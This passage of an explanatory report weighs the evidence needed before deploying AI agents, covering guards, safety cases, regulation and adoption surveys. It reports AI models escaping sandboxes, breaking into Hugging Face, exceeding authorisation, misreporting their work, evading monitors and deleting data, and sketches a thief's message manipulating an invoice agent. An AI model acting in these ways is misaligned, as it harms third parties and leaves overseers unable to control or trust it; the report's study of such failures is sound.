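 It leaves the job of judging harm to the board, though, so the proof no longer covers the question Dickson was asking.

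A model that allows any braking rate from zero upwards is never wrong, but it can't be used to prove that the drone will ever stop. A narrower model can fail in conditions its designers overlooked. If ice reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs almost 17 metres to stop and hits the fence, even though the proof contains no error.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, doubts that there is a workable middle ground. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the idea "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when defending feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when explaining why the work matters. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomed using AI to write verified software but said this was no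 substitute for work on AI safety.

Recent research hasn't settled the dispute. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), learned world models that people can formally analyse are still a vision, although the paper cites early results for parts of it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way a system acts on its predictions.

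### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to its web page. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful systems should act only through verified gatekeepers.

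Ammann's 2026 plan is different. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann says this was because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and physical systems such as energy and transport will follow as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

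The change puts the first applications in software, where Dickson agrees that formal verification works. It doesn't show that he was right about the physical world, because ARIA didn't say that modelling it had proved too hard.

### More freedom for the agent, weaker guarantees

Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She sees better prospects in electricity grids and supply chains, and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. The same limit applies to guards. As the company lets its agent do more, a guard can prove less about the result:

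| What the agent may do | What a guard can ensure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay existing orders in full | The right account, the right amount and only one payment | Whether the order was genuine |
| Pay registered suppliers any amount up to £10,000 | Only registered suppliers receive money | Whether the company owes it |
| Pay anyone, up to a daily limit | The most the company can lose in a day | Who receives the money and why |
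| Email approved addresses | Who receives the emails | Whether what they say is true |
| Run any program in a sandbox | What the program can reach | What it does with anything inside |

In the first row, the order fixes the account and the amount, so the agent decides only whether and when to pay. Ammann suggests something similar for containing much more dangerous systems. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, which would leave it almost no room to hide a message. Most of the jobs people want to give a general agent, such as writing an email, don't have a single correct answer.

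Permissions that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the company lets its agent email the accounts department as well as pay registered suppliers. A thief's message persuades the agent to tell a clerk that Harris has changed banks, and the clerk updates the register. The agent then pays Harris's next invoice into the thief's account. Both guards worked as the company had proved they would, since the email went to an approved address and the payment went to the registered account.

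## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

In the last example, the thief got paid even though both guards worked, because each proof covered only one part of the company's system. Someone has to judge the whole system before it goes live. In several dangerous industries, engineers write this judgement down as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

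A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this agent is safe enough to pay our suppliers". It then gives evidence, in the form of test results, proofs and records, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. Test reports alone don't include this argument.

### A safety case for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company has collected every kind of evidence described so far. Its main claim is that the payment system, including the agent, guard and supplier register, makes at most one wrongful payment per 100,000 invoices within the stated operating conditions. Five smaller claims support it.

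| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the payments that matter | Two accountants agreed on nearly all of a few hundred old invoices | New kinds of invoice will arrive |
| The agent treats the same invoice the same way each time | Repeated runs on a sample | A few runs can miss an occasional failure |
| Wrongful payments are rare in ordinary work | 300,000 live invoices without one, all checked by clerks | The result applies only to this version of the agent |
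| Thieves can't trick the agent | Expert attackers tried and failed | A better attacker might succeed |
| A tricked agent still can't pay the wrong account | Proof about the guard | The register may be wrong |

Only the third claim comes with a number. By the 3/n bound, 300,000 clean invoices put the failure rate below one in 100,000, which uses up the company's whole allowance. The sample included whatever fraud arrived during the test, but thieves may try harder once they learn that a machine pays the bills. To reserve half the allowance for extra fraud, the company would need 600,000 clean invoices, or 600 days of testing. The failed attacks can't supply the missing evidence, because a search that finds no failures doesn't measure how often failures occur.

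The company therefore has to rely on the guard, which can be no more reliable than the register it checks. The register is the weakest part of the system, because the only evidence that it's correct is a procedure that staff are supposed to follow. Before launch, the company would do better to telephone suppliers about every change of bank account, and to hire someone to try to fool the clerks, than to run another 100,000 invoices through the agent.

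None of this proves that a system is safe. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, considers it "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". It still wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### How aviation certifies software

Aviation regulators approve software mainly by looking at how the developers built and checked it, without measuring its failure rate. The main standard, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the strictest level, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it.

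The tests must show that each condition in a decision makes a difference. Suppose the guard pays if the account matches the register and the amount matches the order. Three tests are enough:

1. Both match, and the guard pays.
2. Only the account matches, and the guard refuses.
3. Only the amount matches, and the guard refuses.

If the programmer had forgotten to check the amount, the second test would reveal it.

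The guard could go through this process, but the language model couldn't, because nobody can say which of its billions of parameters implement "never pay an order twice". Measuring how much of the code the tests cover doesn't help either. A network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so one test can run almost all of its code without showing much about how it behaves on other inputs.

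The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers of machine learning to trace requirements to data as well. EASA calls this learning assurance in its 2024 guidance, which it followed with formal proposals in November 2025. Developers define the operating conditions, work out what the training data must contain, show that the data contain it, and test the trained model on separate data. The invoice company would have to show, for example, that the training data included enough short deliveries and corrected bills. It can't easily do so because it bought a model that another company trained on a vast collection of text. The 2024 guidance also assumes that the model stays fixed after approval, and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents.

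UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, is easier to apply to learned systems. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case and have independent assessors examine it. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the case has to address, but sets no pass mark for the vehicle's driving. The manufacturer must also choose indicators to watch on the road, each tied to a claim in the case. If the case claims that the car stops for school buses, the manufacturer should count the times it doesn't. The standard allows statistical evidence where nobody can trace a requirement to code, but leaves a lot to the assessors' judgement.

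### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that safety cases encourage bias, because someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers first look for ways the system could cause harm, and then change the design to eliminate them.

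The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. A company whose agent has worked well for six months could easily make the same mistake.

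Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, focused on the risks and written by people who knew the aircraft. Other defenders reply to Leveson that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack, and that a company can appoint someone to attack it. This seems fair, as long as the critic can see all the evidence and somebody can delay the launch if the critic is right. A critic who joins a week before the launch probably won't change much.

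### The EU AI Act and the Five Eyes advice

European law will require evidence of reliability for some AI systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. The systems must also cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example through backups, and resist manipulation, including inputs designed to cause mistakes.

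The article doesn't say what level is appropriate. It also applies only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy. Paying suppliers isn't listed as high-risk, so the invoice agent is probably exempt, even if it runs on the same model as an agent that screens job applicants.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

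Companies also need technical standards that define "appropriate" in terms they can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver these in 2025 but missed the deadline, which was one of the main reasons for the postponement. Once the European Commission formally lists a standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Until then, each company has to make its own argument about what is appropriate.

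In 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave more practical advice on agents. They told organisations to expect unexpected behaviour, begin with low-risk tasks, restrict what agents can access and keep people in charge of actions with serious consequences. The advice isn't binding and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The invoice company could follow it by letting the agent pay only small orders at first.

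### The Hugging Face incident

A safety case may be necessary before testing begins, because tests can cause harm too. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards for these tests and relied on keeping the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

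OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated, but there had been signs for weeks that they weren't:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent with internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating with one another.
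- By 8 July, agents were back on the internet.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.
- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests. It made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sign and the decision to stop. A safety case might have shortened the delay by identifying isolation as the assumption everything else depended on and specifying who had to stop the tests if that assumption proved false.

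Agents also had a reason to look for help outside. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI saw similar persistence in another model. Earlier models would stop when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. A sandbox that has held models that give up may not hold models that don't. (The invoice agent at least has a way out, since its specification tells it to send anything it can't judge to a clerk.)

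OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after seeing this kind of behaviour.

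Isolation failed again on 20 September, in a second escape, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring worked this time, flagging the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

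*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the Wall Street Journal's account of two problems with GPT-6.1. The model would continue with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. According to the Journal, both problems were worse than in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treated both as failures of alignment.

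The decline from one version to the next matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent. If the invoice company had assumed that GPT-6.1 was at least as reliable as GPT-6, it would have been wrong about whether the agent stays within its permissions. Its guard would still have blocked a payment to an unregistered account but couldn't have stopped the agent from misusing some other tool.

The dishonesty would also have damaged the evidence. If the agent reports that it checked a delivery when it didn't, a clerk who relies on the report will count a payment that was correct by luck as one that was properly checked. The company should therefore take its records from the bank, the guard and the tools rather than from the agent's summary.

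### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation much earlier, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

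The case has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The team running the training writes the case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies.
4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
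5. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's objection, and the vetoes mean a doubter doesn't need a majority. But the critic and the reviewers all work for a company that wants to train the model. OpenAI tries to counter this by holding the leaders of each run responsible in their performance reviews.

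The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on guidelines that include technical advice on the quality of evidence. Under them, developers should track how often models recognise tests, set a level at which this blocks progress, and keep agents' records in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company would need a separate case for deploying an agent.

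### What has happened since October

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the September escape and resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, teams of its own agents tried to break out of the research systems, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity, but this does not rule out a route that takes more effort.

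The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research described several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

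GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased. OpenAI had hoped to train later models from the same base, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. A company considering the newer model should ask for its results on the two kinds of test that GPT-6.1 failed.

By then the proposal was at least partly company practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among its new processes. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI says it no longer relies on sandboxes alone.

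Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine four claims of the kind a safety case might contain, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that political pressure played a part. California sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

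OpenAI has since suggested a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the rule.

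### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

No company can collect all its evidence before launch, because some conditions occur only in real use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts releasing a system to certain users, or applying it to certain tasks, as deployment. A developer can therefore use a staged release, starting small, watching what happens and expanding if the results are good. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra when it limited access to the model's most powerful hacking tools.

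Suppose the invoice company switches to a new model that makes one wrongful payment per 1,000 invoices, 100 times the permitted rate. If the new model handles every invoice, it makes a wrongful payment about once a day. If it handles 5% of them, it makes one about every 20 days. In both cases, the company can't notice the problem until after the first wrongful payment, so the small release helps mainly when mistakes take time to discover. If an auditor needs 30 days to spot the first wrongful payment, the full release will have caused about 30 more by then, while the small release will have caused only one or two more.

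The small release is much less useful for showing that a good model is good. At 50 invoices a day, the company would need more than 16 years to process 300,000. It also can't assume that a good record with £50 orders applies to £10,000 orders, which attract more ambitious thieves. Waymo faced a similar problem when it moved its cars from city streets to freeways.

Monitoring shortens the time between a mistake and its discovery. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

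A low number of reported incidents is weak evidence that incidents are rare. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. OpenAI now publishes regular reports but warns that they describe individual cases and don't show how often models misbehave. To estimate a failure rate, the invoice company should have a clerk check a random sample of all payments, including ones that raised no alert.

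Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the new one misbehaves. The company should keep the old model ready and decide in advance what will trigger the switch. But rolling back the software doesn't recover lost money, and even a quick stop may come too late. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control that lets OpenAI stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of a command, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds.

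In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), one criterion for tracking a dangerous capability is that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework requires safeguards before deployment for capabilities it rates High, and also during development for those it rates Critical, when even an internal test could cause the harm.

Sometimes a company can still learn from use by making an action reversible. The bank could hold each payment for a day, and a database could keep deleted records for a month. Other decisions are permanent. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

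## Whether robustness is what holds deployment back

Collecting this evidence takes time and money, and some people who build agents think the lack of it is the main reason companies don't use them more. Bryan Silverthorn, who leads Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) lab, made this claim at a conference in 2026. Ellison (2026), in *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them*, reports him saying that the question is whether businesses can trust agents with real work, "not whether AI agents are capable enough."

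He has a product to sell, and Amazon repeats his remark on its website in an article promoting a service for building agents. According to the article, automation becomes useful to businesses at just over 90% reliability. An agent at that level fails almost one task in ten, so even Amazon doesn't seem to think companies need near-perfect agents.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, expects reliability to come slowly. A demo that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "Every single nine is the same amount of work." If he's right, reaching 99.9% takes three times as much work as the demo did, even though the success rate rises by less than ten points. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the remaining problems felt like a decade's work. He based this guess on about 15 years of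 seeing how predictions turned out.

Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression, though it roughly agrees with the one to two years per nine that METR's data suggest. We also can't infer from it whether companies will wait for higher reliability before they deploy agents. Karpathy made an exception for vibe coding, in which people accept an AI's code without studying it, usually for projects where a failure does little harm.

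### What the claim predicts

Suppose the invoice company saves £4 on each invoice by using an agent instead of a clerk. A wrongful payment still costs it £2,000 on average, and a clerk's check £2. If the agent's failure rate is f, the company saves on average:

- £4 − £2,000 × f per invoice if nobody checks the agent's work
- £2 per invoice if a clerk checks everything

If the agent fails on fewer than one in 1,000 invoices, the company still does better to leave the work unchecked. But checked work saves money however often the agent fails, so on these averages unreliability can't stop the company from using an agent. It can only add up to £2 per invoice in checking costs.

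Now suppose a check costs £5 because the clerk has to redo most of the work. Checking everything would lose money, so the company should use the agent only if it fails less than once in 500 invoices. In general, if v is the saving from using an agent, c the cost of a check and L the average loss from a failure, unreliability blocks deployment when both of these hold:

- f × L > v
- c > v

If poor robustness is what holds deployment back, we should expect companies to adopt agents quickly where errors do little harm or are easy to detect, and slowly elsewhere. A higher average score shouldn't change this pattern unless the agent also makes fewer of the errors that matter.

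A model's average score can be a poor guide to these errors. Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench tests each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. GPT-5.4 has a higher average score than GPT-6 Astra (65% against 58%), but it passed all 20 attempts on only 25% of the tasks, compared with 46% for Astra. A company that chose between them by average score would pick the worse model for work that nobody checks. To test this prediction properly, researchers would need to know which models companies trust with such work.

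Two examples fit the first prediction. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Migration Tools, Partner Training at AWS Keynote* reports that AI-powered automation handles about 90% of room assignments at the hotel company Marriott. The front desk can often correct a mistaken assignment. DataFlow, which verifies people's credentials, uses four agents to help with its checks but leaves the final decision to humans, and it still cut its cost per case by 52%. Both examples come from an Amazon sales event, where speakers were unlikely to describe failed projects.

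### The fall in trust between July and August

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from VentureBeat's surveys of people who work with AI in companies. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on the August survey of 140 people, about 118 of whom worked at organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of that group, 56% said their organisation already let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or was building systems to allow it within a year. That was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

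The 56% consists of 32% who already allow such changes and 24% who are working towards allowing them. The 32% allow them only for specific low-risk agents or changes, as the first prediction suggests. This restriction is better evidence than a comparison between industries, because a company's budget and culture are the same for its low-risk and high-risk changes.

The fall from July to August is weaker evidence. Each survey drew a different self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August group made the final decision on buying AI (53%, up from 44%), although the figure also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. But the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change their tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. News of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July may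 also have frightened people, but the survey can't show what caused the change.

Among respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61% reported that an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. This result doesn't depend on comparing the two months, and it supports Silverthorn's view that companies have good reason for distrust. It also shows that these companies deployed their systems without knowing that they were reliable.

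Survey estimates of how many companies use agents vary widely. Ellison cites a Cisco survey in which 85% of organisations were experimenting with agents and 5% had moved them into production, but also an S&P Global figure of 31% with at least one agent in production. In VentureBeat's August survey, the figure was more than 80%. These surveys must be measuring different things, and none of them can show that unreliability explains the gap between experiments and production.

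### Code is fast to write and slow to review

Software is a good place to test the claim that robustness holds deployment back, because automated tests catch many errors and developers can undo most changes. Adoption there has been fast, as the claim predicts, and review has become the next constraint.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

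The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. This gave a more cautious estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

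The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times across the company, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company coped by reviewing less:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a human | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, roughly nine times as many changes went without human review as before. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and problems that appear later.

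Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before AI tools were as widespread. The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product:

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
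|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, a stage with code input C and human effort H (each set to 1 before AI) produces:

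- Y = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Getting much more out of this stage would require more human effort or a way to do the work with less of it.

Even a perfectly reliable agent would remove only part of the need for review. Humans reviewed 89% of pull requests at He's company when people still wrote nearly all the code. Review also spreads knowledge among colleagues, and someone has to decide whether a change is worth having even if it works perfectly.

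The number of releases may also have grown slowly for reasons unrelated to review. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users hadn't found them yet. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

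### Growth despite known failures

The agent business seems to be doing well, which suggests that unreliability is not stopping companies from using agents. Anthropic held a record-setting stock market flotation in November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*). Amazon's AI assistant for office work has more than 400,000 users at Amazon alone (TechRadar, *In an era of times of great change*, 2026). By the end of He's study, the company studied attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

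Much of this growth is compatible with Silverthorn's claim, because he says AI is already very useful when a person reviews its work. Cases where people have stopped reviewing it are harder to reconcile with his claim.

In one of these cases, Amazon's own compliance team uses agents to handle 2 billion transactions a day with 96% accuracy. If that figure applies to each transaction, the agents make 80 million mistakes a day. Amazon presumably catches many of them later or loses little from them, but it deployed the agents without waiting for higher accuracy.

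Some software companies have gone further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a system at StrongDM in which humans neither write nor review code. Agents work from written specifications and test scenarios until the software passes. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human with AI were closed without an explicit review.

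*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, but fewer than 30% of those from people who run fleets of agents. Agents may not have caused the whole difference, because humans reviewed only about 50% of the same group's pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

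Companies also keep using agents after serious failures. *Amazon Just Proved AI Ain't The Answer YET AGAIN*, a hostile blog post from Planet Earth and Beyond retelling Financial Times reports, describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a working system in December 2025, leading to a 13-hour outage. After later outages linked to AI-assisted code, Amazon reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. It responded by paying for more review, which is what we would expect from the invoice arithmetic when the check costs less than the agent saves.

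### Other reasons for slow deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies spread slowly because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton study of reliability, think safety concerns slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

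The study by He and colleagues supports the argument about organisations. Developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and twice as many after nine months. Some of this increase may reflect better models, which the researchers couldn't separate from developers' growing experience. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The company, its tools and its budget were the same in both cases, so something about the older code or its technology seems to have made the difference.

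In TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* (2026), Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, lists three obstacles for companies: they fear for their data, can't predict the costs and don't trust how agents behave. Only the last is directly about reliability. Similarly, Gartner, a research firm that Ellison cites, expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk control.

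Garman also said nobody would give high-risk work to an agent with a 35% chance of getting it right. The 35% may be an illustration rather than a measurement, since it is close to the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error when each step has a 99.9% chance of success.

Missing context is hard to distinguish from unreliability, because a customer who gets a wrong answer would call the agent unreliable in either case. When the Spanish bank BBVA used an AWS service that supplies agents with company data, the share of correct answers rose from 54% to 89%, and corrections from experts raised it to 97%. If missing context is a common cause of errors, many companies could make their agents much more reliable without waiting for a more robust model.

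This also weakens software as evidence for the robustness claim. Code is relatively easy to check for errors, but it is also easy to connect to an agent, because it is already text on a computer and comes with tests and a history of changes. Fast adoption in software therefore fits both explanations. Comparing low-risk and high-risk uses within the same company is a fairer test, and the limited evidence from such comparisons favours the robustness explanation.

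### Whether companies need proof

Companies don't ask for proof that a new employee will never make a mistake. They check some of the work, limit what the person can do and accept the losses that remain. They can treat agents similarly, and the companies that already let agents work without checking everything they do mostly seem to do so.

Some people inside companies do ask for more. Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice president at AWS, says in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* that agents often get stuck in security reviews because nobody can guarantee they will always obey the rules. AWS sells a service to address this problem, called Greenlight, which blocks actions that break a company's rules, much like the invoice company's guard. Such a guard may be enough for a security team that wants certainty about a few forbidden actions and can tolerate ordinary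 mistakes elsewhere.

Human review is also limited, because a check is worth little if the reviewer no longer reads what they are approving. Sivasubramanian warns that people who have to approve every step get tired and start approving without looking. At He's company, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

Insurance could cover the losses that get through, but an insurer also needs evidence about how often agents fail. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing £1 million through its agent. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and can charge each company a little over £10,000. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe £1 billion in one year. An insurer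 would probably want to limit its total exposure to any one model or exclude such failures. A company without insurance faces a similar difficulty, because it is liable for its agent's wrongful payments.

### Which uses have to wait

Putting these costs together shows how the effect of unreliability depends on the work:

| Work | If it goes wrong | Checking it | Effect of unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
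| Assigning hotel rooms, building a prototype | Usually cheap to fix | Often unnecessary | Small |
| Paying invoices, changing ordinary software | Can be expensive | Cheaper than doing the work | Smaller savings, because people must review the work |
| Changing a live database without approval | Can destroy data | Too late once the change is made | Blocks unsupervised use |
| Driving a car | Can kill someone | Needs a driver ready to take over | Blocks driverless use, as it did for years at Waymo |

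Poor robustness holds back deployment in the last two rows of the table, but mostly not in the first. In the second row, unreliability makes agents less profitable, but companies can choose to accept more risk in exchange for less review, as He's company did. An agent that strangers can write to may belong further down the table than its record in ordinary use suggests, because an attacker who finds an input that makes it fail can keep sending it.

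Better agents can also move work down the table. The median pull request at He's company grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer changes take longer to review. If an agent does a week's work in an hour and a person needs three days to check it properly, the company has to either wait or use work that nobody has fully checked.

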